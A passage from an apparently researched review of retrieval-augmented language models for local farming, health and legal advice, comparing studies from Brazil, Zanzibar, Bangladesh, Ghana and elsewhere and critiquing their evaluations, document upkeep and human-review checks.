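Suppose $d$ runs from 0 for a local document to 1 for the most distant one. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, the most distant document outranks a local one only if its meaning score is more than 0.5 higher. But a document from just across the border, with a distance of 0.02, needs a lead of only about 0.02. Such a small penalty is sensible for pests and weather, which don't change at the border, but risky for pesticide rules, which can. For legal questions, a system would do better to exclude documents from other jurisdictions.

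Fanuel and colleagues report that AgriRegion reduced hallucinations by 10 to 20 per cent compared with leading models, but they based this figure on how closely answers to 160 questions matched reference answers, not on a count of hallucinations. One of the measures, an F1 score based on shared words, was 0.82 for AgriRegion and 0.70 for GPT-4-Turbo without retrieval.

A higher score doesn't necessarily mean fewer errors. In all six examples the paper prints, GPT-4-Turbo's advice agrees with the reference answer. For instance, GPT-4-Turbo and AgriRegion both give the right range of soil acidity for maize, and AgriRegion mainly adds that the range applies in North Carolina.

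A comparison within AgriRegion is more convincing. Its F1 score fell to 0.67 without retrieval and to 0.62 with random documents, so relevant documents helped and irrelevant ones hurt. The team did not test the system without the distance term, so the benefit of preferring nearby documents is unknown. North Carolina's extension service also publishes a great deal, so the results may not carry over to places with few local documents.

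### National guidelines and laws

Four studies ran the same model with and without retrieval from official guidelines or laws. *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* (Abonizio, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) used the 178 treatment guidelines of Brazil's public health system. *Efficient LLM Distillation for Bangladesh Legal Context* (Kamal, Zaman and colleagues, 2026) used Bangladesh's constitution and national legislation. *MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) tested an offline phone app for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar. For comparison with a rich country, *Bridging Clinical Narratives and ACR Appropriateness Guidelines* (2025) used American guidelines on medical scans.

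| Documents | Model | Measure | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazilian treatment guidelines | Qwen2.5 14B | Open questions answered correctly | 27.9% | 86.7% |
| Brazilian treatment guidelines | Qwen2.5 14B | True-or-false statements judged correctly | 59.4% | 90.0% |
| American scan guidelines | GPT-4.1 | Choice of scan (F1, 0 to 1) | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| Bangladeshi laws | A specially trained 2B model | Overlap with reference wording (0 to 1) | 0.11 | 0.47 |
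| Guidelines for Zanzibar | Gemma 4 E4B | Key facts included in answers | 32.8% | 27.9% |

The Brazilian results are the best evidence that retrieval can fill a local knowledge gap. With the right documents, a fairly small open model did better than Gemini 3.1 Pro, which got 80.0 per cent of the open questions right from memory. Low scores from memory don't prove neglect of poorer countries, because GPT-4.1 also needed the documents to follow American guidelines.

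The Brazilian model got 86.7 per cent of the open questions right when it searched by meaning, but only 58.2 per cent when it searched by keyword. Keyword search was slightly better on the true-or-false statements, perhaps because many of them depended on an exact dose or interval.

Searching the open web was less reliable than searching the guidelines. Google's AI Overview, the AI summary shown above search results, was right on 77.3 per cent of the open questions it answered and 70.5 per cent of the true-or-false statements. It labelled about 70 per cent of the statements true, although only half were, so a nurse checking a wrong dose might well have been told it was correct.

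All the Brazilian questions came from the guidelines in the collection, so the collection always contained the answer. The Zanzibar test was harder in this respect because its 312 cases came from Kenyan nurses. Its collection combined international, British and American guidance with Tanzanian and Zanzibari documents, and these local documents mainly cover midwives' duties, training and standards of service. The test is therefore weak evidence on whether retrieving Zanzibar's own rules would help, but it does show that retrieving generally relevant documents can fail to improve an answer, or even make it slightly worse.

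The collection had something relevant to 96.5 per cent of the Kenyan questions, but the app often picked the wrong passages. Ren gives an example in which the same pregnant patient is described in two ways. When the question mentioned "severe nausea", the app found a section on treatment and named suitable drugs. When the question used the medical term, "hyperemesis gravidarum", the app found a definition and a student exercise, and recommended only "an antiemetic". A larger model might not have solved the problem, since retrieval lowered larger models' scores more than smaller models' on another set of questions.

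Rewriting the system prompt improved the Zanzibar app's answers more than retrieval did. It cut the share of answers that merely told the nurse to refer the patient from 33 to 3 per cent, and raised the share of key facts that answers included from 13.9 to 27.9 per cent. Language models graded all these answers, and nurses have not yet used the app in the field.

The Bangladeshi figures are harder to interpret. A larger model that also used retrieval wrote the reference answers, so the score partly measures how well the small model imitated the larger one. A lawyer rated 50 of the small model's answers at 4.16 out of 5 on average, but did not rate any written without retrieval. The collection leaves out court decisions and the detailed rules issued under each act, which often set fees and deadlines. When users asked in Bangla, the system answered in English.

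*Artificial intelligence-driven clinical guideline recommendations in maternal care* reports accuracy of up to 90 per cent in a test with Colombian guidelines, but the test had only ten questions.

Models can also add unsupported claims to answers based on the right documents. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) examined eight systems that answered questions about EU data-protection law and Luxembourg's civil code. The share of answers with at least one unsupported claim ranged from 8 to 48 per cent. For systems using GPT-5, it ranged from 8 to 36 per cent, depending on the law and the search method.

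An unsupported claim can still be true. Das and colleagues also give figures for claims that contradict the evidence, but some of these are higher than the figures for unsupported and contradictory claims combined. That is impossible under the paper's definitions, so the share of answers that were wrong is unclear.

Questions with a false premise caused particular trouble, for example when someone asks how to use a right that the law doesn't give them.

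### Keeping the documents right

Each AIEP team collected dozens of sources, and some collected more than a hundred, mostly manuals and guidelines from research institutes and government agencies. Staff had to find the documents, negotiate access to some, and read them to remove outdated or irrelevant advice. This work never ended, and teams often duplicated each other's efforts. Collis and colleagues propose a shared collection that any service could use, which several organisations are now trying to build.

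The collections had nothing on some crops. For those, the model has to rely on what it learned in training or on a page about something else. Most of the good, current material was also in English, although one team built a search that could use Swahili documents directly.

Even a current, official manual can give bad advice, as the Kenyan ministry's maize package did in Busia. A model that quoted the package accurately would have passed a test for hallucinations while repeating the bad advice.

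Prices go out of date fastest. If a price changes every week and staff update the collection every four weeks, the stored price is right one week in four. The AIEP teams added live market prices where they could get them.

Laws change less often, but an outdated law can look as authoritative as its replacement. Kamal and colleagues removed repealed provisions from their collection but kept laws from as far back as 1799, because some colonial statutes are still in force in Bangladesh. A filter that preferred recent documents would have hidden these valid laws.

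*Clean & Clear* (2025) explains that British hospitals write their own guidelines, and that their first choice of antibiotic for urinary infections may depend on which bacteria are common locally. A doctor who retrieves the national guideline could therefore get advice that doesn't suit the hospital's patients.

*Fine-Tuning General-Purpose Large Language Models for Agricultural Applications* (2026) proposes that every entry in a farming collection should carry its source, publication date and the region it applies to. It also proposes that the model should express uncertainty or refer the farmer to a local expert when there is little evidence. These proposals are sensible, but the paper does not test them.

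Thin evidence is also hard to detect automatically. Ren tried to do so by measuring how similar each passage was to the question. Even the strictest cut-off, which kept only 11 per cent of passages, let through more irrelevant or vague passages than specific ones and discarded three-quarters of the specific ones.

Training a model on local facts, as Singh and colleagues did in Bihar, avoids searching a collection for each answer, but the facts still go out of date. Training can also make a model less likely to use a correction. With keyword search, the model's accuracy on true-or-false statements was 73.9 per cent after one round of training on Brazil's guidelines, compared with 90.0 per cent for the untrained model. Abonizio and colleagues suspect that the trained model partly overrode what it retrieved. Further training that rewarded correct verdicts raised accuracy to 95.3 per cent. But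 if a guideline changed after training, a model that relied on what it had learned could keep recommending the old dose.

### Checking an answer against lists and people

The most developed test of checking farming advice against an official list comes from Ghana. *Pezego-HITL* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that drafts pest advice, then checks whether the pesticide's active ingredient is registered, whether it suits the crop's growth stage and whether the dose is within the limit. A local extension officer reviews the draft before it reaches the farmer.

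In 1,240 simulated cases, 94 per cent of the answers followed every rule. A judge model scored the answers, after its verdicts had agreed fairly well with those of experts (a kappa of 0.77). The result shows that the system mostly followed the list, but not that the recommended products worked or that farmers could buy them. The team also surveyed 30 officers and 36 farmers about whether the system was useful and whether they trusted it, but did not measure harvests.

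To save time, the system reuses advice that officers have already approved, but only if the crop, pest and growth stage match exactly. It also adds a location score, weighted 0.6, to a score for the description of the damage, weighted 0.4, and the total must be at least 0.83. The location score must therefore be at least 0.72, even if the two descriptions are identical. In AgriRegion, by contrast, a close enough match in meaning can outweigh any distance.

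The system reused approved advice in about 60 per cent of the simulated cases, which could greatly reduce the time people spend reviewing answers. Suppose an officer serves 1,000 farmers who each ask two questions a month, and each check takes two minutes. Checking every answer would take about 67 hours a month, but only 27 if the system reused 60 per cent of them. However, reused advice isn't checked again, so if Ghana banned a pesticide, the system could keep recommending it until someone removed the old answers.

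A clinic service could check drugs in the same way against the national list of essential medicines, which sets out what the public health system should stock. No published test of such a check seems to exist. Penda's staff remembered their tool recommending drugs that are unavailable in the country, and the check would catch some such recommendations, but a listed drug may still be out of stock at the clinic.

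The AIEP services already use soil and weather data, but the effect of these data on the advice is also untested. The field trials suggest that soil maps will help with some questions more than others. A map would be a good guide to whether a farmer in western Kenya needs lime, but a coarse map would miss the differences in soil nitrogen between neighbouring plots in Tlaxcala.

Users could supply some facts that no list contains, such as whether the local shop stocks a product and what it costs today. A farming service could call farmers a week after advising them and ask whether they found the recommended fertiliser, what it cost, and, if they couldn't find it, what the shop had. A thumbs-up button is unlikely to collect these facts, since Penda's button did little even to reveal harmful advice. Nobody appears to have tested whether farmers' reports would improve later advice to others in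 the district.
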